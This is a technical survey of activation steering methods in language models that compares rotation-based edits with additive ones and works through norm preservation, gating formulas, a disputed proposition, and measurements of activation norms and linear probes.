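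With d = (1, 0), the activation (−3, 4) is 126.9° from the prototype. Setting t to 0.315 turns it by 40° and gives about (0.27, 4.99), the same result as in the pseudo-rotation example. If the probe's normal and the prototype were the same vector, the two methods could make identical edits. The vectors will usually differ, because the normal of a classifier trained to separate two groups doesn't generally point along the difference between their means.

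Rotating in a plane set by the activation can raise the concept score further than rotating in a fixed plane, but it also changes coordinates that the fixed-plane rotation leaves alone. The activation used to illustrate Angular Steering, (3, 4, 12), is 76.7° from the concept direction (1, 0, 0). Rotating it halfway along the arc toward that direction gives about (10.2, 2.5, 7.6), with a concept score of 0.78. Rotation in the fixed plane could raise the score to at most 0.38, but it left the third coordinate at 12.

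With t = 1, every edited activation would point in the same direction. The activations would differ only in length, which the next normalization step removes, so the next block would receive the same input for every edited token. A strong rotation can therefore erase nearly everything the model has computed about a token, even if it preserves the activation's norm exactly.

You and colleagues apply the edit at one or more selected layers and pass the result to later layers. The change therefore persists in the residual stream, whereas Angular Steering edits a normalized copy and has to repeat the rotation before each block. They call the method training-free, and no component learns by gradient descent, but it still needs labeled pairs of answers, and someone has to choose the layers and the gate's settings.

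### The gate of Spherical Steering

The gate sets the fraction t separately for each token. It compares the activation with two opposite prototypes, d for truthful answers and −d for hallucinated ones. Since the prototypes are opposite, the activation's cosine with one is the negative of its cosine with the other. If s is the concept score, the gate computes:

p_T = e^(κs) / (e^(κs) + e^(−κs)), p_H = 1 − p_T

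δ = p_H − p_T

The exponentials come from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays a role on a sphere like that of the bell curve on a line. The constant κ determines how sharply the values respond to a change in direction. A positive δ means that the activation is closer to the hallucinated prototype. The fraction is then:

t = 0 if δ ≤ β, and otherwise t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β), kept between 0 and 1

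Here β is the threshold at which steering starts, and α is the largest fraction of the arc that an activation can cover. This α is different from the one in activation addition. The formula for δ simplifies to −tanh(κs), so the gate depends on the activation only through its concept score.

This example of the gate's behavior uses κ = 20 and β = −0.15, the values from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026), and sets α to 0.6.

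| Concept score before | δ | Fraction t | Angle to d before | Angle to d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.76 | 0 | 87.1° | 87.1° |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 90.0° | 83.0° |
| −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 92.9° | 48.7° |
| −0.10 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 95.7° | 40.1° |

Unlike the gates of pseudo-rotation and Adaptive Angular Steering, this one has no jump, because t rises from zero at the threshold. But t rises very steeply when κ is large. The four activations start within 9° of one another and finish as much as 47° apart. Their order also reverses, so the activation that started furthest from the truthful prototype finishes closest to it. A smaller κ would make t rise more gradually.

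You et al. tested the gate's contribution in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing steering with the gate to a version that rotated every token's activation by the same fraction of its arc. They scored free-form answers by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Without the gate, the score fell sharply once the fraction exceeded 0.6. With the gate, it stayed stable even at α = 1. The ungated version also preserved the norm, so preserving it wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

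Gates can also help additive methods preserve a model's general abilities. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, added the same gate to four methods fitted for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, including Spherical Steering and contrastive activation addition. The gate weakens steering according to a prompt's distance from the examples of unwanted behavior. With it, all four methods kept accuracy on tests of general knowledge and mathematics close to the unsteered level, but their truthfulness scores were 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without it. Comparing gated rotation with ungated addition therefore can't show that rotation itself keeps a model coherent. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* notes a similar limitation in some of its own Spherical Steering results, because it didn't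 include an ungated rotation.

### The three planar methods compared

You et al. say that their method rotates activations in the original space, without the low-dimensional projection that Angular Steering relies on. Each activation still moves within a plane, but the plane differs from one activation to the next.

| | Angular Steering | Householder pseudo-rotation | Spherical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
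| Plane | One for all tokens and layers, from the concept direction and a PCA axis | The activation and the normal of its layer's probe | The activation and its layer's prototype |
| Angle | A target position chosen by the user | A turn predicted by a neural network | A fraction of the angle to the prototype |
| Gate | None in the basic version; in the adaptive one, edits activations with a positive component along the concept direction | Edits activations that the probe classifies as negative | Sets the fraction by comparing the activation with two opposite prototypes |
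| Training | None; averages and PCA | A probe and an angle network for each edited layer | None; averages |
| Held constant besides the norm | The off-plane part and the length of the in-plane part | The proportions among components perpendicular to the normal | The proportions among components perpendicular to the prototype |

Pseudo-rotation and Spherical Steering preserve the proportions in the last row but not the size of the components. The components grow when an activation starts on the negative side and turns toward a right angle. In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate grew from 4 to 4.99.

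### Rotations that leave the single plane

Several methods from 2026 also keep the norm fixed but allow activations to move in more than one plane. The closest to Spherical Steering is COAST, proposed in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. The user chooses a concept score, and COAST searches all vectors with that score and the original norm for the one that causes the least change along other directions. The candidates form a circle of latitude around the concept direction, or its counterpart in higher dimensions. Slerp always picks the candidate nearest to the original activation.

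It measures this damage as (h′ − h)ᵀΣ(h′ − h), where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. A change of a given size therefore counts as more damage in directions where ordinary activations are large. The search starts at the slerp point and takes small steps along the latitude, each in the direction that reduces the damage most. Staying on the latitude keeps the concept score and the norm fixed.

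For (3, 4, 12), going halfway along the arc gave (10.2, 2.5, 7.6). The vector (10.2, 4, 7) has the same norm and concept score but keeps the second coordinate at 4, so COAST would move toward it if changes to that coordinate were penalized especially heavily. The extra dimensions make this choice possible. If changes in every direction were penalized equally, the slerp point would be best, and COAST would not improve on it.

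In the paper's tests, the gain over slerp was small. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' accuracy on six benchmarks differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points in any of four models. The paper also reports a strong correlation between its damage measure and lost accuracy, but it varied the steering strength to get the data points. Stronger steering should increase both, so the correlation doesn't show that choosing a better point at the same concept score protects the model.

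Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, enlarge the steering plane into a subspace of k dimensions:

h′ = h + B(Q − I)Bᵀh

The k columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and Q is a k × k rotation matrix. The Stiefel manifold in the title is the set of all matrices with such columns. With k = 2 and fixed axes, the formula is the offset rotation of Angular Steering. The rotation preserves the norm for any k. Bunin and colleagues say that every earlier rotation method they know of is a case of k = 2. However, no single choice of B and Q could reproduce pseudo-rotation or Spherical Steering, because those methods use a different plane for each activation.

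In four dimensions, a rotation can turn two separate planes by different amounts. This could help if a behavior depends on several directions, as Bunin and colleagues believe refusal does. They learn both B and Q from the model's responses instead of starting from a difference of means, and they report stronger effects on refusal than addition or planar rotation produces. A larger subspace can also contain more of the activation, which allows larger turns. Bunin and colleagues found that steered activations ended up nearly perpendicular to the originals. A single edit can make an activation perpendicular to the original only if at least half of the original's squared length lies in the subspace, although smaller turns in successive layers could add up.

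Replacing Q with its transpose exactly reverses the rotation. Applying the rotation takes little compute because the formula doesn't require the full rotation matrix.

COBRAS, the method of Dalili and colleagues, computes a separate steering direction for each activation. It stores activations from desired and undesired examples and treats them as points on a sphere. It then estimates how to move the undesired group to the desired one with the least departure from random drift over the sphere, which is known as the Schrödinger bridge problem. The solution gives weights to the stored examples. For a new activation, COBRAS averages the directions toward the desired examples, giving more weight to those nearby, and subtracts a similar average for the undesired ones.

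COBRAS moves the activation a short step along an arc in the resulting direction, then computes a new direction and repeats. Each step lies in a plane, but the plane can change between steps, so the path can bend. Activations in different regions of the sphere can also move in different directions, which helps if no single direction separates good from bad behavior everywhere. The step length depends partly on p_H from Spherical Steering, and a separate gate shortens the steps for prompts unlike the stored examples.

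Dalili and colleagues found that replacing the spherical geometry with straight-line geometry lowered performance on the target task and on others. But following a bending path is slower, and COBRAS in its standard form added 32% to decoding time. Using a quarter of the stored examples and only two steps cut this to 7% but lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 points.

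## What the algebra proves about norms, addition and rotation

The rotation methods described so far keep an activation's norm fixed, while activation addition usually changes it. Short calculations show how much this difference can matter and settle a published dispute about whether Angular Steering preserves the norm.

### Addition and ablation as rotations

Vu and Nguyen show that addition and ablation become rotations once one rescales their results to the activation's original norm. The proof starts by splitting the activation into a part along the concept direction d and a remainder h⊥ at a right angle to it. If u is the unit vector along h⊥ and θ₀ is the angle between h and d, then:

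h = (h·d)d + h⊥ = ‖h‖(cos θ₀ · d + sin θ₀ · u)

Adding αd changes only the amount of d:

h + αd = (h·d + α)d + ‖h⊥‖u

The result is still a combination of d and u, so it lies in the plane that h and d span. Rescaling it to the original norm gives:

h′ = ‖h‖(cos θ₁ · d + sin θ₁ · u), where cos θ₁ = (h·d + α) / ‖h + αd‖

This has the same form as h, with θ₁ in place of θ₀. Addition followed by rescaling therefore rotates the activation from θ₀ to θ₁ within that plane. Ablation is the case α = −h·d, which makes cos θ₁ zero, so θ₁ is always 90°.

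The table applies these edits to h = (3, 4, 12), with the concept direction along the first axis. The last row adds a rotation in the fixed plane of the first two axes.

| Edit | Result | Norm | Concept score | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 0.23 | 0° |
| Add 10 | (13, 4, 12) | 18.1 | 0.72 | 32° |
| Add 10 and rescale | (9.3, 2.9, 8.6) | 13 | 0.72 | 32° |
| Ablate | (0, 4, 12) | 12.6 | 0 | 13° |
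| Ablate and rescale | (0, 4.1, 12.3) | 13 | 0 | 13° |
| Fixed plane, target 0° | (5, 0, 12) | 13 | 0.38 | 20° |

Rescaling an activation changes its norm but not its concept score or angle. So if an effect of adding a vector depends only on the activation's direction, some rotation produces the same effect.

Addition can't reach every position in the plane. Because the amount of u stays positive, the final angle to d always lies strictly between 0° and 180°. Vu and Nguyen count this as a restriction that rotation removes. In the activation's own plane, however, the other half of the circle has little use. At 270°, (3, 4, 12) becomes about (0, −4.1, −12.3), which removes the concept component and reverses the rest of the activation. When Vu and Nguyen steered in this plane around the full circle, benchmark accuracy dropped at most angles but stayed close to the unsteered level near 90°. Some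 of that drop may come from positions that addition can't reach.

Aparin and Gaintseva use the equivalence in the opposite direction. For any concept score γ between −1 and 1, they choose α separately for each token so that addition reaches exactly that score. Solving the equations above for α gives:

α = γ‖h⊥‖ / √(1 − γ²) − h·d

Rescaling the result to the original norm then gives exactly the same vector as Spherical Steering with the same target. For example, going halfway along the arc from (3, 4, 12) to the concept direction gave (10.2, 2.5, 7.6). Adding 13 along the first axis gives (16, 4, 12), which has a norm of 20.4 and rescales to the same point. Ordinary addition differs from this kind of rotation only in the norm and the choice of strength for each token.

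Addition and rotation also differ in how quickly the angle grows with the strength of the edit. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to convert the length of an update into an angle, for networks that keep the norm of the residual stream constant. If the update has length s and is perpendicular to the activation h, rescaled addition turns the activation by arctan(s/‖h‖), which approaches but never reaches 90° as s grows. An alternative uses s/‖h‖ itself as the angle, in radians, which grows without limit. For an activation of norm 13, an update of length 13 gives 45° by the first rule and 57° by the second, and an update of length 26 gives 63° and 115°.

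Rescaled addition gave the lowest loss in the medium and large GPT-style models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Those models learned with a fixed norm from the start, so the result may not apply to steering a model that is already trained. But it is evidence against treating rescaled addition as a crude approximation to some better rotation.

### The limit on rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen describe Angular Steering as a generalization of addition and ablation. Their proof supports this for rotation in the plane of h and d, but their proposed method rotates in a fixed plane, which generally doesn't contain h. For (3, 4, 12), rescaled addition raised the concept component to 9.3 by shrinking the third coordinate from 12 to 8.6. Rotation in the fixed plane leaves the third coordinate at 12, so no angle can raise the concept component above 5.

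Ablation comes closer to having an equivalent rotation in the fixed plane. Rotating to a target of 90° gives (0, 5, 12), while rescaled ablation gives (0, 4.1, 12.3). Both have a concept score of zero, but their directions differ by about 4° because rotation moves the concept component onto the second axis, while rescaled ablation removes it and stretches everything else in proportion.

The fixed plane also limits how far the activation as a whole can turn. A half-turn within the plane moves it the most. If proj(h) is the in-plane part, the angle between the old and new activations is then:

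2 arcsin(‖proj(h)‖ / ‖h‖)

Rotation in the plane can change the direction of (3, 4, 12) by at most 45°. If only a tenth of the activation's length lay in the plane, the limit would be 11.5°, whatever target the user chose. Addition, by contrast, can bring any activation almost into line with d if α is large enough.

In experiments that compare the two methods, trying every rotation angle never turns an activation past this limit, but increasing α eventually pushes every activation toward the same direction. If the model's output stays coherent across the full range of rotations but not of additions, the limit on turning alone could explain the difference. Testing whether the constant norm contributes requires comparing edits that turn the activation equally far.

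### Whether the target-angle shortcut preserves the norm

Dang and Ngo state in Proposition 1 of their January 2026 paper that the target-angle shortcut of Angular Steering does not preserve norms for general angles. They attribute incoherent output, particularly in small models, to the resulting distortion, and propose a method that they say avoids it.

Their proof considers a target of 0°. Since the rotation matrix for 0° is the identity, they expect the formula to return the activation unchanged. If the activation has coordinates c₁ and c₂ along the two axes of the plane, the formula gives:

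h′ = h − (c₁b₁ + c₂b₂) + √(c₁² + c₂²) · b₁

For h′ to equal h, the last two terms must cancel. Because b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, this requires c₂ = 0 and c₁ ≥ 0, so the in-plane part must already point along b₁. Dang and Ngo correctly conclude that h′ differs from h for most activations, then infer that the norms of h′ and h must differ too.

That last step doesn't follow, because two different vectors can have the same length. Any rotation other than the identity changes some vectors while keeping their lengths, and the paper's method depends on this to change activations without changing their norms.

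Pythagoras's theorem settles the matter for every target angle. Let q be the off-plane part of h. It is perpendicular to both axes, so:

‖h‖² = ‖q‖² + c₁² + c₂²

The shortcut keeps q and replaces the rest with √(c₁² + c₂²) · v(θ), where v(θ) = cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂. The axes are perpendicular and have length one, so the squared length of v(θ) is cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. Since v(θ) also lies in the plane, it is perpendicular to q, and therefore:

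‖h′‖² = ‖q‖² + (c₁² + c₂²) · 1 = ‖h‖²

The adaptive version either applies the same formula or leaves the activation unchanged, so it also preserves the norm. Dang and Ngo use essentially the same argument a page later to prove that their own rotation matrix preserves norms.

Proposition 1 is therefore false as stated. The proof shows that rotating to a target of 0° is not the identity, which is a separate matter from whether the rotation preserves the norm. Addition leaves every activation unchanged when α = 0 but generally changes the norm at other strengths. The target rotation preserves the norm at every angle, although no angle leaves all activations unchanged.

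The shortcut would fail if the axes weren't perpendicular, for example because a programmer forgot to remove the overlap between them. With the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a target of 0°, the formula would turn (3, 4, 12) into about (4.2, 0, 12), changing the norm from 13 to 12.7. This doesn't make Proposition 1 correct, because Dang and Ngo assume perpendicular unit axes in the proof and construct such axes in their method. Rounding errors can also change the norm slightly, but they affect the rotation matrix too.

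The correction changes the meaning of one of Dang and Ngo's experiments. To test whether norm preservation matters, they applied the shortcut and their rotation matrix in the same layers with the same angle, and found that only the matrix steered well. Both formulas preserve the norm, so the norm can't explain the difference. The experiment instead compares two kinds of rotation, since the shortcut turns activations to a target and the matrix turns them by an offset. Dang and Ngo had also chosen the angle that worked best with the matrix.

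### How normalization cancels a change of norm

Even when an edit changes an activation's norm, the next block may receive the same input as if the norm had been preserved, because RMSNorm cancels any rescaling. With a gain of one in every coordinate, RMSNorm turns both (13, 4, 12) and its rescaled version (9.3, 2.9, 8.6) into (1.24, 0.38, 1.15). If the edit is made in the residual stream, the next block therefore computes the same update from either version. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that normalization makes any earlier modification "effectively norm-preserving". This cancellation weakens the case for preserving the norm by hand.

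In practice, the cancellation is not quite exact because the usual formula adds a small constant ε to the mean square before taking the root. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that this prevents division by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) notes that, for a closely related normalization, a small ε leaves the results concentrated near the sphere of radius √n. For the activation (3, 4, 12), an ε of 0.00001 would change the result by less than one part in ten million.

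The norm still matters in the residual stream because each block adds its update to the unnormalized activation. Suppose the next block's update has length 6. That is 46% of the activation's norm if the norm is 13, and 33% if it is 18.1. If the update is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the shorter activation by 25° and the longer one by 18°.

This is the only way in which a change of norm in the stream can affect the model, apart from the tiny effect of ε. To see why, let F be the update that the next block computes. Multiplying the activation by c before the block gives:

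c · h + F = c(h + F/c)

The block computes the same update F whether or not the activation h is multiplied by c, so the result, ch + F, points in the same direction as h + F/c. The next normalization removes the overall factor of c, and the same argument applies at every later block. Multiplying an activation by c is therefore equivalent to leaving it unchanged and dividing all later updates to that token by c. In the example, addition without rescaling makes c about 1.4, so later updates have 72% of the weight they would have after rotation to the same direction. The equivalence holds even in models such as Gemma 2 that also normalize each update before adding it, because the update still depends only on the normalized activation.

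A larger norm thus makes a steered direction harder for later layers to change. Suppose a later block responds to steering by adding −6 along the concept direction. After addition, this takes (13, 4, 12) to (7, 4, 12) and lowers the concept score from 0.72 to 0.48. After rotation, it takes (9.3, 2.9, 8.6) to (3.3, 2.9, 8.6) and lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.34. But the larger norm also weakens the effect of every other later update, including those needed to produce a sensible next word. We can't determine from the algebra alone which effect matters more for coherence.

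The algebra predicts that the effect of the norm depends on the layer, because earlier edits leave more updates to reweight. After the last block there are no updates left, and the model normalizes the activation once more before converting it into scores for each possible token, so addition and its rescaled version give the same probabilities. Ordinary models show a similar reweighting as their norms grow with depth. Zhang and colleagues describe how deeper layers contribute progressively less in models that normalize before each block, and cite earlier work that calls this the "curse of depth".

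### Edits made after normalization

The cancellation applies to edits in the residual stream, as in Spherical Steering and the experiments of Aparin and Gaintseva. Angular Steering instead edits the normalized copy, which enters the block without being normalized again, so any change the edit makes to the vector's length reaches the block.

Here the norm has a direct effect. An attention block computes how much each token draws on the others by multiplying two sets of vectors, queries and keys, which are linear maps of its input. In a standard block, doubling the input of every token roughly doubles both sets and so quadruples the scores, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. The MLP's output also depends on the norm of its input.

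An addition after normalization could greatly change the length of the block's input. With a gain of one everywhere, normalization turns (3, 4, 12) into about (0.4, 0.5, 1.6), which has a norm of 1.7. Adding 10 along the first axis would then make the vector about six times as long, whereas adding it before normalization would leave the length of the block's input at 1.7. Dang and Ngo warn that norm distortion moves activations outside the range that later computations normally receive. The concern is reasonable for edits after normalization, although the method they criticize doesn't distort the norm. For edits in the stream, the next normalization removes the distortion from the block's input.

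Rotating the copy preserves its length, but the norm of the residual stream can still change. The block computes a different update from the rotated copy than from the original, and that update may be longer or shorter. Angular Steering therefore guarantees a fixed norm only at the block's input, whereas Spherical Steering guarantees it in the stream at the edited layer.

An experiment with additive steering suggests that the location can make a practical difference. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at layer 24 worked less well than one at layer 25, but moving it to just after the normalization at the start of layer 25 made it work as well. The paper concludes that passing through the normalization limited the vector's effect. Results from one location may therefore not hold at the other, but the experiment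 involved learned vectors at one point in one model, so it doesn't show which location is better for rotation.

### Why a fixed length can still produce an unfamiliar input

The argument for keeping the norm fixed after normalization assumes that a block's usual inputs all have about the same length. This is only partly true, because the learned gain places those inputs on an ellipsoid, where their length depends on their direction.

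Two dimensions are enough to show the consequence. Take the activation (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1, and a gain of (2, 1). Normalization without the gain leaves the activation at (1, 1), on a circle of radius √2, or about 1.41. The gain turns it into (2, 1), which has length 2.24. Every possible output (x, y) lies on the ellipse:

x²/8 + y²/2 = 1

Rotating (2, 1) onto the second axis without changing its length gives (0, 2.24), but the only points of the ellipse on that axis are (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The rotated vector is 58% longer than anything the normalization step can produce in that direction. Rotating (2, 1) onto the first axis gives (2.24, 0), which is 21% shorter than the corresponding point of the ellipse, (2.83, 0). Both rotations preserve the norm but give the block an input that no activation could have produced.

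Rotating before the gain avoids this. Turning (1, 1) onto the second axis gives (0, 1.41). The gain leaves this point unchanged, and it lies on the ellipse. Any other edit in the residual stream, including addition, also ends up on the ellipse after normalization and the gain. For example, adding 10 to the first coordinate of (1, 1) gives (11, 1), which becomes about (2.82, 0.13). Addition in the stream therefore keeps the block's input within the possible set at any strength, while rotation after the gain generally does not. An edit made after the gain would have to change the vector's length along with its direction to stay on the ellipse.

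The size of this departure in a real model depends on how unequal the gains are and which coordinates the steering plane involves. It may be small, because a rotation in a fixed plane leaves the off-plane part of the activation unchanged, and that part may account for most of the activation's length. One could measure the departure by dividing each entry of the steered vector by its gain and comparing the length of the result with √n, which is almost exactly the length an unmodified input gives.

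Staying on the ellipsoid doesn't ensure coherent output either. With a very large α, addition moves almost every token's activation to nearly the same point on the ellipsoid, much as rotating all the way to the prototype does in Spherical Steering. Ordinary activations occupy only some parts of the ellipsoid, and the algebra doesn't identify which parts.

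## What measurements of activations show about norm and direction

To find out where activations lie in unsteered models, researchers have measured how much norms vary within a layer. They have also tested whether a classifier can detect a concept from an activation's direction, its norm or both.

### How similar norms are within a layer

Pham and Nguyen based their case for rotation on the claim that activations in the same layer have roughly the same norm, which they call magnitude consistency. They ran questions with correct and incorrect answers through Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, then drew box plots of the norms at the answer tokens in each of the 32 layers. The boxes were narrow in all three models, for both correct and incorrect answers.

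The plots use a logarithmic scale, which makes differences within a layer look small. A 25% difference in norm takes up only a tenth of the distance between 10 and 100. Pham and Nguyen don't give the spread as a number, but they call norm consistency "a necessary condition" for editing methods to maintain. The plots don't establish this, because a property that several working models share may be a by-product of their training. Testing whether a model depends on consistent norms requires changing the norm and measuring the effect.

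Later papers measure the spread with the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = (standard deviation of the norms) / (mean norm)

Aparin and Gaintseva computed it for seven models on ten collections of text, including web pages, stories, scientific papers, news and code. The table gives their results for a layer three-quarters of the way through each model, averaged over the ten collections.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
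|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |

At the last prompt token, the Llama and Qwen models fit Pham and Nguyen's description fairly well. Pham and Nguyen also suggested that more powerful models have more consistent norms, since the boxes were narrower for Llama 3 and Mistral than for Llama 2. The table doesn't support this, because the smallest Llama model has the lowest CV at the last prompt token and the largest has one of the highest.

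The spread also depends on the text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ranged from 5.2% on biomedical questions to 13.2% on news articles. For Gemma, it ranged from 17.5% on biomedical questions to 88.1% on scientific papers.

### The exception of Gemma

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's norms vary more because the model also normalizes each block's update before adding it to the residual stream. But measurements by Dalili and colleagues suggest that this design doesn't fully explain the variation. They ran 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA through eight models and computed the CV of the norms at the last token in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from the same family, the CV stayed between 5.4% and 12.8% from the fourth layer onward. Aparin and Gaintseva found a CV of 51.5% for the 9B model on TruthfulQA prompts.

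The two measurements used different tokens as well as models of different sizes. Aparin and Gaintseva used the last token of the prompt, while Dalili and colleagues used the last token of a question followed by an answer. This choice can matter a great deal, since the 9B model's CV falls from 52.7% at the last prompt token to 21.1% over generated tokens. Measuring both Gemma models at the same tokens would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

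Dalili and colleagues found narrow spreads in most of the other models too. In the four models used for their main experiments (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), the CV was at most 8.5% in every layer from the fourth onward. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was below 3% in the first three layers but reached 14.6% in one of the later layers. They take these results as support for treating a layer's activations as points on a sphere.

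Rotation doesn't depend on this approximation. As Aparin and Gaintseva point out, preserving the norm means that each token keeps its own norm. The same rotation can therefore be applied whether a model's norms vary widely or are nearly equal.

The spread of norms matters more for addition. In an earlier example, adding a vector increased an activation's norm from 13 to 18.1, or by 39%. If 13 is the layer's mean norm and the CV is 8%, the new norm is almost five standard deviations above the mean. With Gemma's CV of 52.7%, it is less than one standard deviation above. If unusual norms cause breakdown, the same percentage increase should do more damage in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma. Testing this prediction would require steering the models, which these measurements did not involve.

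The spread in norms also determines how evenly a fixed vector rotates the activations of different tokens. Suppose α = 10, the mean norm is 13, and the activations start at a right angle to the concept direction. With a CV of 8%, addition rotates an activation by 40° if its norm is one standard deviation below the mean and by 35° if it is one standard deviation above. With Gemma's CV, the angles are 58° and 27°. The objection that the same α affects tokens differently is therefore much stronger for Gemma than for Llama or Qwen, at least among last prompt tokens.

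### The first token

The figures for all prompt tokens range from about 100% to 479%, which seems to contradict magnitude consistency, but most of this variation comes from the start of the prompt. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token can have a far larger norm than the others, and the CV at each position settles to a steady level after the first few tokens.

A single outlier can produce such figures. If 99 tokens have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 100, the CV is about 495%. Pham and Nguyen measured only answer tokens, so their plots exclude the start of the prompt. The averaged statistics for generated tokens also exclude it, and they give a CV between 11% and 16% for the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. The base Llama model has a much higher CV, 89.6%, which Aparin and Gaintseva associate with its unconstrained generation.

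Aparin and Gaintseva describe the first token as an attention sink, meaning that attention heads give it a large share of their weight regardless of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studied tokens in Qwen3-4B whose activation vectors have extremely large entries, known as massive activations. Once these entries appeared, the vector's norm stayed stable through the middle layers, and its direction was similar across layers and across inputs from different tasks. A vector that barely changes with the input can carry little information about it, so its large norm can't indicate that a concept is strongly present.

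The outlier's large norm makes addition and rotation affect it differently, whatever the concept. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 and the others have a norm of 20, all at a right angle to the concept direction. Adding a vector of length 20 turns the ordinary tokens by 45° but the first token by only about 1°. Rotating every activation by 45° turns the first token as far as the rest. If later tokens depend on the first one as an attention sink, rotation could disrupt the model in a way that addition largely avoids.

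This risk depends on which tokens a method edits. Dalili and colleagues start steering at the last prompt token, so they don't edit the first token of any prompt longer than one token. Researchers who steer every position need to treat the first token separately before they can attribute a difference between addition and rotation to the norms of ordinary activations.

### Growth with depth

Activation norms are similar only within a layer. Vu and Nguyen plotted the norms of activations from harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and described them as growing exponentially across layers.

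A model thus handles activations with very different norms in one forward pass. An activation whose norm is unusually large for its layer may be ordinary for a later layer, so a large norm is less likely to be harmful in itself. It could still be harmful in a layer where it is unusual, since the updates that later blocks add may be suited to the norms that usually occur in those blocks.

Aparin and Gaintseva found that the CV of the norms at the last prompt token was lowest after the final block in every model they tested. The CV is the spread divided by the mean, so it can fall even as norms grow with depth.

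### What probes can detect from direction and norm

To find out where a model encodes a concept, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on three versions of each activation: the full vector h, the vector divided by its norm (h/‖h‖), which keeps only the direction, and the norm alone (‖h‖). They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and the film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. The table gives the accuracies averaged over the seven models.

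| Dataset | Full activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probes that used only the norm scored between 45.2% and 57.9%; guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%.

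For Llama and Qwen, the close match between the first two columns is partly expected because their norms are nearly equal. Dividing by them is almost the same as dividing every activation by one number, which hardly affects a linear probe. Gemma is a harder test because its norms vary much more. Its probe accuracy on SST-2 was 71.6% with the full activation, 71.0% with direction alone and 48.8% with the norm alone. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that norms can vary widely without encoding the concept.

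The result for truthfulness in Gemma is weaker. Probes scored only 57.6% on the full activation, 58.4% on direction and 51.7% on the norm, so they found little evidence of truthfulness in any of the three. On the same dataset, probes on the norm alone scored 57.9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and above 50% in all seven models. The norm may carry a faint trace of truthfulness, or of some difference in wording between the two classes. The scores could also be due to chance, especially as the models were tested on the same dataset and their errors may be related.

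A linear probe on a single number, such as the norm, can only separate two classes with a threshold. It would miss a concept if one class had both the shortest and the longest activations and the other fell in between. A norm-only score near 50% therefore rules out a simple tendency for one class to have longer activations, but not every relation between the norm and the concept.

Refusal provides similar evidence about direction, because the opposite signs Vu and Nguyen found for harmful and harmless prompts came from normalized activations. Vu and Nguyen also cite *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte et al., 2024) as evidence that normalizing activations makes probes more accurate. Aparin and Gaintseva found almost no change in accuracy, but in both studies the probes did at least about as well without the norm.

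None of these tests addresses Pham and Nguyen's idea that the norm represents the intensity of a meaning. The probes distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, for example, but not mildly positive reviews from enthusiastic ones. Testing the idea would require examples graded by strength, to see whether the norm helps predict the grade once the direction is known.

### Why a probe doesn't show what the model uses

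A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses this information or that turning the activation toward the concept direction will change the model's behavior. An activation's angle to one vector also doesn't fully determine its direction. The probes could use thousands of coordinates, whereas planar steering turns an activation within two dimensions.

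A failed probe does not show that the norm is unimportant either. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared what probes could detect with the effects of changing the activations. It mainly used Pythia-410M, a small model with LayerNorm, the older normalization that also subtracts the mean. Probes identified a word's part of speech with 82.3% accuracy from the full activation, 81.6% from direction alone and 29.7% from the norm alone, compared with 16.7% by chance.

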